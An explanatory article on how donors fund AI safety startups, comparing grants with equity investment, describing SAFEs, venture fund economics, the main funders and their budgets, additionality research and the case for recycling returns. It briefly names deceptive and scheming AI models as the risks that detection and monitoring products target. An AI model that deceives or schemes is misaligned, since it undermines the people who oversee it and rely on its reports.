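# Impact investing and grantmaking as ways to fund AI safety startups

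## Grants, equity and the donors who choose between them

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, both when people use the systems to do harm and when the systems pursue aims nobody intended. Outside the AI companies, donors pay for much of this work, mostly through grants. But some safety organisations are companies, and a donor can also buy a share of a company in the hope of both a social benefit and a financial return. This is usually called impact investing.

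Suppose a donor has $1 million, and a team of founders wants to build tools that detect deceptive behaviour in AI models. If the team registers as a nonprofit, the donor can make a grant, which is money for a charitable purpose with no claim to repayment or ownership. The donor gets the research, progress reports and, in the United States, usually a tax deduction. If the team registers as a company, the donor can make an equity investment, which pays out if the company is sold, goes public or distributes profits. The donor gets no deduction, but holds a contract that in ten years may be worth nothing or many millions. The donor also gets the research, though the company may change it to suit its customers.

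A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but a company can accept a grant, and some grantmakers give grants to companies. These grants aren't always easy to make. When the Long-Term Future Fund, an early source of small AI safety grants, closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profits and policy-adjacent work.

### How a grant works

Some funders take applications, while others mostly find grantees themselves. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began granting at scale in 2026, offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and answers in five days on average, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the nonprofit funding platform Manifund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder in the field, finds most of its grants through its own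 research. Applicants' chances can be low. A small programme hosted by Manifund, grantmaking.ai, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications.

The grantmaker then has to judge the plan and the people. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient, describes a fairly qualitative process. Grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants. They reserve numerical estimates for narrower questions, such as the chance that a bill passes Congress. They also ask former co-workers about the applicant, since applicants have an incentive to present their own data favorably.

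An unrestricted grant lets the organisation spend on anything within its charitable purpose, while a restricted grant pays for a named project or part of the work. If a team with a restricted grant finds a better idea partway through, it must ask the grantmaker before spending the money on it. Grantmakers can also promise further money if the team reaches agreed milestones.

When a grant runs out, the organisation needs a renewal, and people may lose their jobs if it doesn't come. A renewal is the closest nonprofit equivalent to a company's next funding round, except that nobody puts a price on the organisation. Renewals can be large. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, reports $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. That is more than double the previous four years of support. An organisation can also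 spread its dependence over several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters behind the research nonprofit's 2025 commitments.

In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025) criticised grants as funders practise them for being restrictive and very slow, for "funder chicken" (each funder waits for another to pay first), and for budgets based on cost instead of value. Under such budgets, a nonprofit that does $10 million worth of good on $1 million gets a grant of about $1 million, so it builds up no surplus, and its founders own nothing that grows with its success. Some grants have since moved faster, including $10 million for a mathematicians' institute that Coefficient Giving approved 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant there now needs active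 sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, but Coefficient's open calls still allow up to three months for a decision.

### How early equity works

Very young companies rarely sell shares outright, because nobody can say what a share is worth. Most use a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity, which Carolynn Levy created in 2013 at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The investor pays now. The shares come later, automatically, when the company holds a priced round, meaning one in which new investors agree on a price per share. A SAFE is not a loan and has no repayment date. Usually the only term to negotiate is the valuation cap, and Y Combinator's *The SAFE* gives the arithmetic:

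ownership = investment ÷ post-money valuation cap

So $100,000 at a $10 million post-money cap buys 1%. According to the law firm WSGR, the post-money calculation counts all the money raised on SAFEs but not the new money in the priced round, so the investor owns 1% just before that round and less just after it. Further SAFEs dilute the founders and existing shareholders but not other post-money SAFE holders, according to Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money SAFEs*. The cap sets only a maximum price, and Y Combinator warns founders in its *SAFE User Guide* that the investor may get more than the estimated share if the priced round values the company below the cap. At a $5 million valuation, the same $100,000 would buy roughly 2%.

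The 1% stake later shrinks through dilution, because each time the company issues new shares to investors or staff, every existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. If three funding rounds each sell 20% of the company, an early holder keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the original stake. Dilution of 50% is therefore a fair guess for a company that raises money several times, and it turns 1% into 0.5%.

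The investor sees cash only at an exit, which normally means a sale of the company or a stock market listing. If a buyer pays $1 billion, the sum is:

1% × (1 − 50%) × $1 billion = $5 million

That is fifty times the investment. On the same terms the donor with $1 million would start with 10%, end with 5% and collect $50 million. The sum also works backwards. After 50% dilution, the company has to sell for $20 million before the investor is even. And if the only possible outcomes were a $1 billion sale and a total loss, the investor would need a one-in-fifty chance of the sale to break even on average, before allowing anything for the years of waiting. (Real sales are messier. Investors often hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff get anything. This matters in small sales and hardly at all in a billion-dollar one.)

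### What a venture fund adds

A donor can sign a SAFE directly with a startup or invest through a venture fund that picks the companies. The fund's outside investors, called limited partners, are typically pension funds, endowments, foundations and rich families. Its managers commonly charge about 2% of the fund each year and keep about 20% of the profits. The fund lasts about ten years. The managers choose companies in the first few years, then support them and wait for exits.

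A $50 million fund on those terms would pay $10 million in fees over ten years, leaving $40 million for forty investments of $1 million each. If the exits bring in $150 million, the outside investors first recover their $50 million. The managers then keep $20 million of the $100 million profit, and the outside investors get the rest, for a total of $130 million. That is 2.6 times their money, or about 10% a year if all of it went in at the start and came out at the end.

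Most of the forty companies will probably return little or nothing, so reaching $150 million will depend on one or two of them. If 39 companies return $30 million between them, the fortieth has to return $120 million. A fund manager therefore cares less about whether a company will survive than about whether it could become enormous. A firm that earned a steady $5 million a year from testing AI models might be very useful and still be a poor fit for an ordinary venture fund. Mission-focused funds, such as Safe AI Fund, work in much the same way but use a different test to choose investments.

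### What counts as a safety startup

A safety startup is a young nonprofit or company whose main work aims to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. That work might be alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring AI agents, or protecting models from theft. The definition is based on main work rather than name, so it excludes Safe Superintelligence, which is trying to build superintelligence. It also excludes Anthropic and OpenAI, although all three employ people who work on safety.

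Some commercial AI companies are hard to classify as safety startups. Mozilla Ventures, a $35 million fund set up by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, has made some 55 investments, and ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* names Credo AI and Fiddler AI among them. Both sell software that helps businesses oversee the AI they already use. AI security firms, which defend such systems against attackers, are also hard to classify. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that these firms took more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of such deals fell. Companies of both kinds count as safety startups only so far as their methods also help with much more capable systems, which is hard to judge from their marketing.

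### Who the donors are

Coefficient mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the best-known wealthy individual donor. He supplied $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Moskovitz supplied $29 million.

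Pooled funds let smaller donors share a grantmaker. The Astralis Foundation combines money from more than a dozen donors and refuses any from major AI companies or their employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time staff member.

Those AI company employees may soon be the most important donors. Anthropic has gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders 80% of their equity. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year, to all causes, once both companies have listed. The lower figure assumes an annual payout of 10%, according to the technology news site TNW, and it changes with the share price. For *Open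 questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One answered that 10% seemed, if anything, too low. Chen, who founded Manifund, also suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends on AI.

Several of these donors use both grants and equity. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants and also invests for profit in its areas of interest. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million in seed grants and companies up to $5 million in venture investment, sometimes much more. Coefficient also invests, and according to Manifund it expects to have put several hundred million dollars into AI and biosecurity companies by the end of 2027. By default it will donate its equity in these companies to a malaria charity,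 so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes the arrangement, under which any profit will buy bed nets.

### How much money there is

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety. By mid-2026 the total over all years was still under $5 billion, on the best guess of 80,000 Hours, but giving is now rising very fast. Manifund tracks 13 funders:

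| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

These numbers are rough. Many are guesses based on public statements, and some dollars appear twice because one funder pays another. Coefficient Giving's own figure, which covers a narrower set of programmes, is $351 million for 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The 2026 total includes committed grants that organisations will spend over several years.

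Venture capital operates on a much larger scale. Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) reports that investors put a record $510 billion into startups worldwide in the first half of 2026. For the first three quarters, Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier, while Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) gives $679 billion. Estimates of AI companies' share also vary. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) puts it at almost two thirds of the world total in the third quarter, and Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026) at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the United States over nine months. The estimates for 2025 differ more. Foley's *What’s new in venture capital* (2025)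 gives AI 51% of global funding up to September, while Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) gives it a little over a quarter for the whole year, presumably because they define "AI company" differently.

By the American figure, AI companies raised about $427 billion in nine months, roughly 230 times what the 13 funders expect to give in all of 2026. Safety startups could have raised little of that money. OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of the world's venture funding in the first half of the year, and Huxiu puts early-stage companies' share at 12.5%. Still, Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter, more than philanthropists had given to AI safety in total up to that summer.

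### What speaks for each route

People who favour grants point out that some work has no customer, such as research on systems that don't exist yet or findings that do the most good when anyone can read them for free. A grantee also doesn't have to grow quickly or please a buyer. But a grant pays for work only once, and a nonprofit depends on a few funders and can't offer shares to an engineer who is considering a job at an AI company.

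A donor who buys equity may get the money back and be able to use it again. A company can offer shares to staff, raise far more from ordinary investors than donors could supply, and learn from its sales whether anyone wants what it makes. But it may shift its research towards whatever sells, and the donor may be unable to withdraw the money for a decade. Other investors might have funded the company anyway, in which case the donor's investment made no difference, or lacked "additionality". Founders can also lose control to later shareholders. Partly for this reason, some register their company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

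## When a donor's money makes a difference

Suppose the donor with $1 million buys a tenth of a company whose tools later prevent a serious accident. The donor may deserve a large part of the credit or none of it, depending on what would have happened to the company if the donor had kept the money. An investment has additionality if it causes something that would otherwise not have happened, or would have happened later or less well.

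In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article for impact investors, Paul Brest and Kelly Born distinguish three kinds of impact. Enterprise impact is the good that a company does compared with a world without that company. Investment impact is the part of that good that exists only because a particular investor put money in. Nonmonetary impact is whatever investors and fund managers contribute besides money, such as advice, introductions to customers or pressure to keep to the mission.

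Enterprise impact is hard to establish. Brest and Born give the example of a company that makes bed nets. The nets are easy to count, but malaria may have fallen because of a vaccination programme in the same region. A startup that monitors AI agents can similarly count its customers, but it can't easily find out whether its monitor prevented more dangerous failures than a rival's would have. Even if the company does a lot of good, an investor made no difference if somebody else would have put in the same money at the same time.

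### The argument against market returns

Brest and Born doubt that investors can often earn a full market return and also make a difference. Their argument has four steps:

1. An investment has impact only if it increases the quantity or quality of a company's social outcomes beyond what would otherwise have occurred.
2. Money does this only if the company can put more capital to use, and gets more of it or gets it more cheaply than it otherwise would.
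3. Neutral investors, who care only about financial return, will fund any company that they expect to pay the market return for its level of risk.
4. So an investor who insists on the same return offers the company nothing that neutral investors wouldn't.

A mission-driven investor can therefore make a difference in two ways. One is to make a concession by accepting a lower return or a higher risk than the market would. The other is to exploit a market friction, an obstacle that keeps neutral investors away from a good investment. Brest and Born think that buying shares in large listed companies achieves nothing, but that private markets have enough frictions for some investments to have an effect.

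Brest later restated the case with two other Stanford professors in *How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value* (Brest, Gilson and Wolfson, 2018). They distinguish value alignment, which is owning only companies one approves of, from creating social value. Alignment is fairly easy, but an investment creates social value only if it lowers the company's cost of capital or otherwise causes it to do more good. They are more sceptical of asset managers' claims because the managers rarely tie their own fees to social results.

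The argument depends mostly on the claim about neutral investors, which Audrey Choi disputed in a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Choi points out that if sensible investments got ample funding automatically, there would be no need for a venture capital industry. This is right, but venture capitalists look for overlooked companies every day, so a donor has to find companies that they have overlooked too. Choi also thinks it matters more whether change happens on a large scale than which investor caused it. That may be a good principle for a pension fund, whose money would never have gone to charity, but a donor who could make a grant with the same money has to care which investor caused the change.

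Brest and Born also say that a concessionary investment has impact "virtually by definition", provided that the company can use the capital. This seems too strong, because another investor might have made the same concession. As they acknowledge, a subsidy can also hide a company's inefficiency or crowd out healthy competition. For example, a donor who subsidizes a mediocre seller of AI tests may make it harder for a better one to compete.

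### What an investor can offer

Debra Schwartz of the MacArthur Foundation listed five benefits that an impact investor's capital can bring, and Brest and Born added a sixth, perspicacity. The table matches each benefit to a kind of safety startup that could use it. The matches are illustrations, and the companies named may not have made such deals.

| Benefit | What the investor offers | A safety startup that could use it |
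|---|---|---|
| Price | A lower expected return, for instance by accepting a higher valuation cap | A model-testing firm with steady income and little prospect of becoming huge |
| Pledge | A guarantee that covers part of a lender's or insurer's losses | AI Underwriting Company, which creates standards and insurance for AI risks |
| Position | A claim that ranks behind those of other investors | A security company whose other investors fear a small sale |
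| Patience | More years before an exit | An interpretability company at the stage Goodfire was at before it had a product |
| Purpose | Flexibility to suit the company's needs | Apollo Research, which builds monitoring products and also does research |
| Perspicacity | Money for an opportunity that ordinary investors don't see | A team of alignment researchers with a good method and no sales experience |

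Investors have to give something up to provide most of these benefits. Perspicacity is the exception, because an investor who understands a company better than the market does can pay an ordinary price and still make a difference. Perspicacity depends on market frictions, of which Brest and Born list six: imperfect information, unjustified scepticism, inflexible institutional practices, small deals, a lack of exits and poor governance.

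Of the reasons a donor's money might make a difference, imperfect information fits AI safety best. A generalist investor can check a startup's revenue but will struggle to judge whether its deception detector works. A donor who has followed the research for years may be able to tell, and may also know the founders. Funds often ignore small companies because careful checks cost about as much for a $150,000 investment as for a much larger one. A donor who already knows the team has done much of the checking, so small deals cost less.

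Inflexible practices matter too, since an ordinary venture fund will turn down a useful company that can't become enormous. Scepticism probably matters less than it did. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) lists nine investments for the year to date, three of which included Lightspeed, a large conventional venture firm. The last two frictions, few exits and weak legal systems, are much more typical of developing countries than of San Francisco.

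Some evidence from other fields suggests that investors make the most difference when companies struggle to raise money. *A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024) summarises investor impact as strongest for young, financially constrained companies in underdeveloped markets, most of them privately owned. A typical safety startup is young and private, but the American AI market is highly developed. *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (Lerner, Lithell and Phillips, 2025) finds, using confidential data on companies and their workers, that impact investors are more likely than other private equity firms to back businesses in disadvantaged areas or with minority founders. This doesn't tell us how many of those companies would have found money elsewhere.

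Investors can also make a difference by bringing in other investors. The Packard Foundation put $1 million of equity and then a $10 million low-interest loan into EcoTrust, a sustainable forestry firm, partly to show mainstream investors that such forestry can be profitable. Tideline's *Catalytic Capital* calls money "catalytic" if it accepts extra risk or a lower return and so enables investment by others that would otherwise be impossible. A donor with a reputation for technical judgement could likewise attract other investors to a safety startup. But if the founders would have persuaded those investors themselves two months later, the donor has only saved them two months.

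### The Founders Pledge report

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, asked John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt to investigate whether impact investing is a good way to do good. Their *Impact investing report* (2018) concluded that it usually isn't the best way. A longer version, *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing*, explains the main worry with an example. Someone saves a woman having a heart attack by performing clumsy CPR, but if they pushed a paramedic aside to do it, they left her worse off than if they had done nothing. An investor who displaces a better investor likewise makes things worse than if they had not invested.

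Halstead and Hillebrandt compare impact investing with donating the money now and with investing to give (choosing investments purely for profit and donating the proceeds later), rather than with doing nothing. On this view, every dollar of return an impact investor sacrifices is a dollar a charity could have had. A grant to a company is the extreme case, an investment in which the investor loses everything.

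They found more room for additionality in venture and angel investing (angels are individuals who back very young companies) than in public stock markets, where profit-seekers can buy whatever impact investors sell. Displacement is still a risk with small private companies, even for an investor who accepts a low return, because another impact investor may be willing to accept the same return. They therefore recommend looking in areas that are unfashionable among both socially motivated and ordinary investors.

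Founders Pledge concluded that impact investing might be a good option for people who meet four conditions:

- they work on an important problem that other investors neglect
- they do venture or angel investing
- they accept a financial sacrifice
- they know something that lets them reliably spot promising companies before others do

The report favours donating over impact investing except in cases like a company with a revolutionary meat alternative that is close to financial viability and that all other investors have for some reason ignored. It estimates that effective donations have more than ten times the impact of a leading impact investing platform, but it compared only one platform, in fields other than AI safety.

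AI safety meets some of these conditions today. Donors can invest at an early stage, and people who work in the field often know things that ordinary investors don't. Donors decide for themselves whether to accept a sacrifice. It is doubtful, though, that the field is neglected, because Coefficient Giving now invests in AI companies on a large scale. A donor who finds a promising safety startup should therefore expect other mission-driven investors to have found it too.

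Readers of the report raised several objections. One is that an investor may get the money back, so an investment can't be compared directly with a donation (the difference depends on what a returned dollar is worth later, which the next section covers). Another is that the supply of money influences what companies people found. Founders learned which business models worked from decades of risky investment in consumer internet companies, and patient money might make the same learning possible in more useful fields. Mission-driven money might therefore matter even if every round it funds would have been filled without it, because researchers who know it exists are readier to leave their jobs and start companies. This effect seems plausible for AI safety, but it is very hard to measure, and displacement estimates for individual rounds don't include it.

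### Two formal models

*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models investors who compete to own socially valuable companies. It distinguishes wanting to own good companies from wanting there to be more good in the world, and identifies strategies that produce both more impact and higher returns than the most common forms of social investing.

An investor who wants to change outcomes can lose less money and achieve more than one who wants to own a good company. In an invented example, two safety startups each need $10 million. A monitoring company can offer shares worth $10 million, so ordinary investors would fund it. Investors who want to own a good company compete for it, and the winners accept shares worth $8 million for their $10 million. They lose $2 million, and the company does what it would have done anyway. An evaluations company can offer shares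 worth only $9 million, so ordinary investors refuse. An investor who wants to change outcomes funds it and loses $1 million, but the company wouldn't exist without that investment.

Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. In the example, if the evaluations company found a way to make its shares worth another $1 million, ordinary investors would fund it, and the mission-driven investor could fund something else that ordinary investors wouldn't.

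Oehmke and Opp (2024) model the investor's problem more exactly in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*. In their model, a company can use clean or dirty production. Dirty production earns more but is worse for society. The founder needs outside money, but outsiders can't see how hard the founder works, so they will provide only a limited amount. Profit-seeking investors have unlimited money and compete until they just break even. There is also one socially responsible fund, with one of two mandates.

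Under a narrow mandate, the fund counts only the harm that companies in its own portfolio do. It then buys companies that would have been clean anyway, breaks even and changes nothing. Under an impact mandate, the fund counts harm compared with what would happen if it didn't invest. If it gives enough weight to that harm, it will pay a dirty company to become clean. It always loses money on this because it has to make up for the profits the founder gives up, so in this model a fund that earns the full market return has no impact.

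For a fund with limited money, Oehmke and Opp derive a ranking rule, the social profitability index (SPI). It divides the fund's total gain, in money and avoided harm, by the amount it has to invest. In the simplest case, where the founder cares only about money and the fund counts all of the harm to society, the formula is:

SPI = (Δφ − Δπ) ÷ (Δπ + λF)

Switching to clean production avoids harm of Δφ and reduces profit by Δπ. F is the expected payout to all outside investors, and λ is the share of it that the fund insists on holding. The fund therefore pays a subsidy of Δπ plus a fair price of λF for its stake.

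Suppose a company could add a check for deceptive behaviour to its monitoring software. The check would prevent $6 million of harm and cost $1 million in profit, and the fair price of the fund's stake is also $1 million. The index is (6 − 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.5. If the company would have added the check anyway, the index is zero, however much good the check does. A fund can therefore do better by investing in a rather harmful company that it can improve than in an admirable one that doesn't need the fund's help.

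Not all of this applies to safety startups. Oehmke and Opp assume that everybody can see which technology the company uses, so the fund can write its choice into a contract. A contract that obliges a company to do good research on deception would be much harder to write. Their main model is also about companies that do harm, with positive side effects treated in an appendix, whereas a safety startup is supposed to reduce harm from other companies' systems. Finally, they assume, rather than show, that profit-seekers will fund anything profitable. Their result that the fund must lose money to make a difference therefore isn't evidence against Brest and Born's exception for investors who see what others miss.

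One of their results is more encouraging for donors. When a clean company can't raise as much as it could usefully spend, the two kinds of money together produce more clean output than either could alone.

### A seed round and a later round

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. A safety startup is raising a $2 million seed round and still needs the last $500,000. Allowing for the chance that it fails, it would do as much good as $10 million of well-chosen grants. If the donor stays out, there are three possibilities:

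- With a probability of 60%, another investor steps in immediately and nothing changes.
- With a probability of 25%, another investor steps in six months later. Each month of delay costs the company 2% of the good it would do, so this costs 12%, or $1.2 million.
- With a probability of 15%, nobody steps in and the company never starts, which costs the full $10 million.

The expected difference that the donor makes is:

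(25% × $1.2 million) + (15% × $10 million) = $1.8 million

That is $3.60 worth of good grants for every dollar invested, before counting any money that comes back. Most of that value comes from the 15%. If somebody else would always have stepped in eventually, so that the 15% belonged with the 60%, only the $300,000 from avoided delay would remain, or 60 cents per dollar. The result depends just as much on the estimate of the company's value. If the company is worth only $2 million of good grants, the donor's contribution falls to 72 cents per dollar, and a grant would do more good unless the investment pays something back.

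Two years later, the company looks likely to do $100 million worth of good, ten times as much as before. It is raising $50 million, and investors have offered $150 million. The donor can invest $500,000 in the round, but if the donor declines, somebody else will almost certainly take the shares. Say there is a 1% chance that the company ends up $500,000 short, and that raising 1% less money would reduce the good it does by 1%. The expected difference is then 1% × 1% × $100 million, or $10,000. That is two cents of good per dollar invested, even though the company is better and less risky than it was at the seed stage.

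In practice, some seed rounds have enough money and some later rounds aren't oversubscribed. Later rounds are nearly always larger than first financings, so the 9.3% of dollars that went to first financings in New Market Pitch's nine deals doesn't show a shortage of early money.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. Hillebrandt and Halstead suggest asking whether the market is efficient, whether it is crowded with neutral or socially motivated investors, and whether the investor has better information than others. They admit that nobody will ever be certain, but consider an evaluation incomplete without an estimate. A donor can also ask the founders how long the round has been open and who else has made an offer, though founders have reasons to make the round sound popular. If four seed investors each estimate their impact separately, they may all take credit for saving the same company.

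The difference a donor makes also depends on whose money they displace. A displaced profit-seeker will put the $500,000 into another startup, which probably has nothing to do with safety. A displaced mission-driven funder will probably spend it on another safety project. So displacing a mission-driven funder wastes less than the Founders Pledge report might suggest, as long as that funder has another good project to support.

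### Whether profit-seekers would build the products anyway

Some people in the field reply that all this gives profit-seekers too much credit. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues this in *The case for AGI safety products*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can automate safety research. Hobbhahn expects billion-dollar safety companies to emerge, but still sees a need for mission-driven ones, because somebody often has to create a market first and Hobbhahn thinks this one would take years to appear by default. A purely commercial firm would also struggle to build good tools, because the people who understand the risks best mostly work at nonprofits and leading AI companies. And it would react to customers' problems as they came up, which is too late for a catastrophe that has to be prevented the first time.

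Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make a similar point about markets in BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*. They argue that even if someone will inevitably build a given safety product, getting it six months sooner could matter a great deal. Companies could take card payments online from the 1990s, for example, but nobody built a really developer-friendly way to do it until Stripe, founded in 2010. Online messaging had existed for decades before Slack.

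These are reasonable arguments, but they are mostly about founders. Stripe shows that a profitable gap can stay open for years because nobody capable has tried to fill it, but not that capable founders who try will be unable to raise money. If Hobbhahn is right that talent and ideas are the bottleneck, then the people who start a safety company may have a very large impact while their investors have very little. The case for a donor's investment also depends on whether ordinary investors would refuse these particular founders or make them wait.

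That premise looks weaker than it used to. Zorz's count of seed deals suggests that investors aren't waiting for proof that businesses will pay to protect their AI. *How profits can drive AI safety*, from the AI publication Transformer, describes backers of safety startups as seeking returns, with safer adoption of AI as a side effect. But Transformer also doubts that purely profit-driven solutions will address the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival. The premise therefore holds up best for products whose main customers don't exist yet. A donor who funds a tool to detect scheming by future AI systems is much less likely to displace other funders than one who funds protection against data leaks.

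Hobbhahn and BlueDot also have an interest in the answer. Hobbhahn published the essay alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, and Mawby is building a safety company. But Hobbhahn admits to worrying about motivated reasoning and says the case fails if work on today's products doesn't transfer to more powerful systems.

A more basic objection is that funding a safety startup may do harm. In the LessWrong comments on Mawby and Landes's *AI safety needs startups*, one person worried that AI companies would use each new alignment technique to race harder while keeping risk at the same level. Another thought that safety companies almost always end up making things worse. The response was that money and national security drive the race regardless, and that too few safety startups have gone off course to call it a pattern. If the critics are right about a particular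 company, its enterprise impact is negative, and the more additional the investor's money was, the more harm the investor did.

### Grants that displace other grants

Grants can also fail to make a difference. If a donor gives $500,000 to a well-known safety nonprofit, Coefficient Giving may just give $500,000 less. *Competition with a Common Purpose* (Jaag, 2026) models nonprofits that compete for donations while valuing each other's work. It distinguishes fundraising that brings in new money from fundraising that moves money from one organisation to another. The more closely two organisations share a purpose, the less either gains by taking the other's money. Moving money can still be worthwhile if it goes to the more effective of the two.

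Likewise, when a donor displaces a grant from a funder such as Coefficient, the funder can spend the money on its next-best project, so the donor has in effect funded that project. If that project is nearly as good, the donation does nearly as much good. If Coefficient already funds everything it thinks worthwhile, the donation achieves much less. Displacement is still less of a problem for grants than for equity in this respect, because displaced grant money generally stays in charity, while displaced venture money could go anywhere.

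Grants also have their own problem, funder chicken, which Manifund complains about and in which each funder waits for another to pay. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and two funders each think it would do as much good as $300,000 of their usual grants. A funder who pays gains a net $200,000 of value. A funder who waits gains $300,000 if the other pays and nothing otherwise, so waiting is better whenever the other has more than a two-thirds chance of paying. If each thinks the other has a 70% chance of paying, both wait and the project gets nothing.

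Careful thinking about additionality makes the free-rider problem worse, because a funder who wants to give only where nobody else will has a good reason to wait and see whether anybody does. Oehmke and Opp similarly find that if harm falls equally on a large number of self-interested investors, none of them will put money into a fund that sacrifices returns to reduce it. Coordination can solve this, and so can one participant with enough at stake to act alone. Coefficient is such a participant in AI safety, but its dominance also gives other funders a reason to wait for it to act.

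Venture investors have less reason to wait, because whoever invests early gets a larger share at a lower price. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) proposes that donors act as quickly, and gives the example of Timaeus, an interpretability research group. In August 2023 Timaeus got its first $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, people who each decide how to spend a budget from Manifund. A $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund followed that autumn. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that sum, or $32 million, and calculates a 53-fold return on the roughly $600,000 raised in 2023.

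But the 53-fold figure measures Timaeus's growth, and the regrantors can't take credit for all of it. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, says that the first grant let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have", so the project would probably have gone ahead without the grant, only later. That may still have been an excellent use of $143,000. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If that is roughly right, starting a useful safety project three months sooner could be worth far more than its cost.

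## Recycling returns compared with granting the money now

Recycling means spending the proceeds of one mission-driven investment on further investments or grants. Its main difficulty is that money returned in eight years may not be worth much if starting a safety project three months sooner can be worth more than the project's first grant.

Recycling returns can let a donor fund more work with the same money. A donor who invests $1 million in safety startups and gets back 1.5 times the money every eight years can invest $1 million now, $1.5 million in year 8 and $2.25 million in year 16, and still have about $3.4 million in year 24. The original $1 million would have funded $4.75 million of investments, whereas a grant would have spent it once. Even if each invested dollar did only half as much good as a granted one, the investments would have done more than twice as much good as the grant.

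The argument for recycling returns is more convincing for a foundation that builds schools than for one that funds AI safety. A school that opens in 2042 is about as useful as one that opens today, but safety research in 2042 may come far too late, or the field may by then have more money than it can use.

### The break-even formula

Whether recycling beats a grant depends on five quantities:

- g is the good that a dollar does if the donor grants it now
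- b is the additional good that an invested dollar does directly, through the company it pays for
- R is the multiple of the investment that comes back on average, after failures and fees
- T is the number of years until it comes back
- d is the safety discount rate, the yearly rate at which a dollar spent on AI safety loses effectiveness by being spent later

A dollar that the donor grants after T years does g ÷ (1 + d)^T of good. Investing therefore beats granting now if:

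b + gR ÷ (1 + d)^T > g

The investment also has to do more good than putting the money in ordinary investments and granting the proceeds later. If ordinary investments grow by 7% a year, a dollar granted after T years does g × (1.07 ÷ (1 + d))^T of good, where g is the good done by a dollar granted now and d is the donor's annual discount rate. This is more than g if d is below 7%. So donors should compare a safety startup with an index fund if their discount rate is below 7%, and with a grant made now if it is higher.

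An investment that returns 1.5 times the money after eight years earns about 5.2% a year. At a discount rate of 20%, a dollar granted after eight years does less than a quarter as much good as a dollar granted today, so the $1.50 does only as much good as 35 cents of grants today. The investment therefore beats a grant if b is more than about 0.65g, meaning that the company's work does more than about 65% as much good per dollar as the grant would. At this discount rate, investing to give does much less good than granting the money now, since it turns a dollar into $1.72 that does only as much good as 40 cents of grants today.

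At a discount rate of 5%, the $1.50 is worth slightly more than a dollar of grants today, so the investment beats a grant even if the company does no good. But the $1.72 from ordinary investments is worth $1.16 of grants today, so the startup investment beats ordinary investments only if b exceeds about 0.15g.

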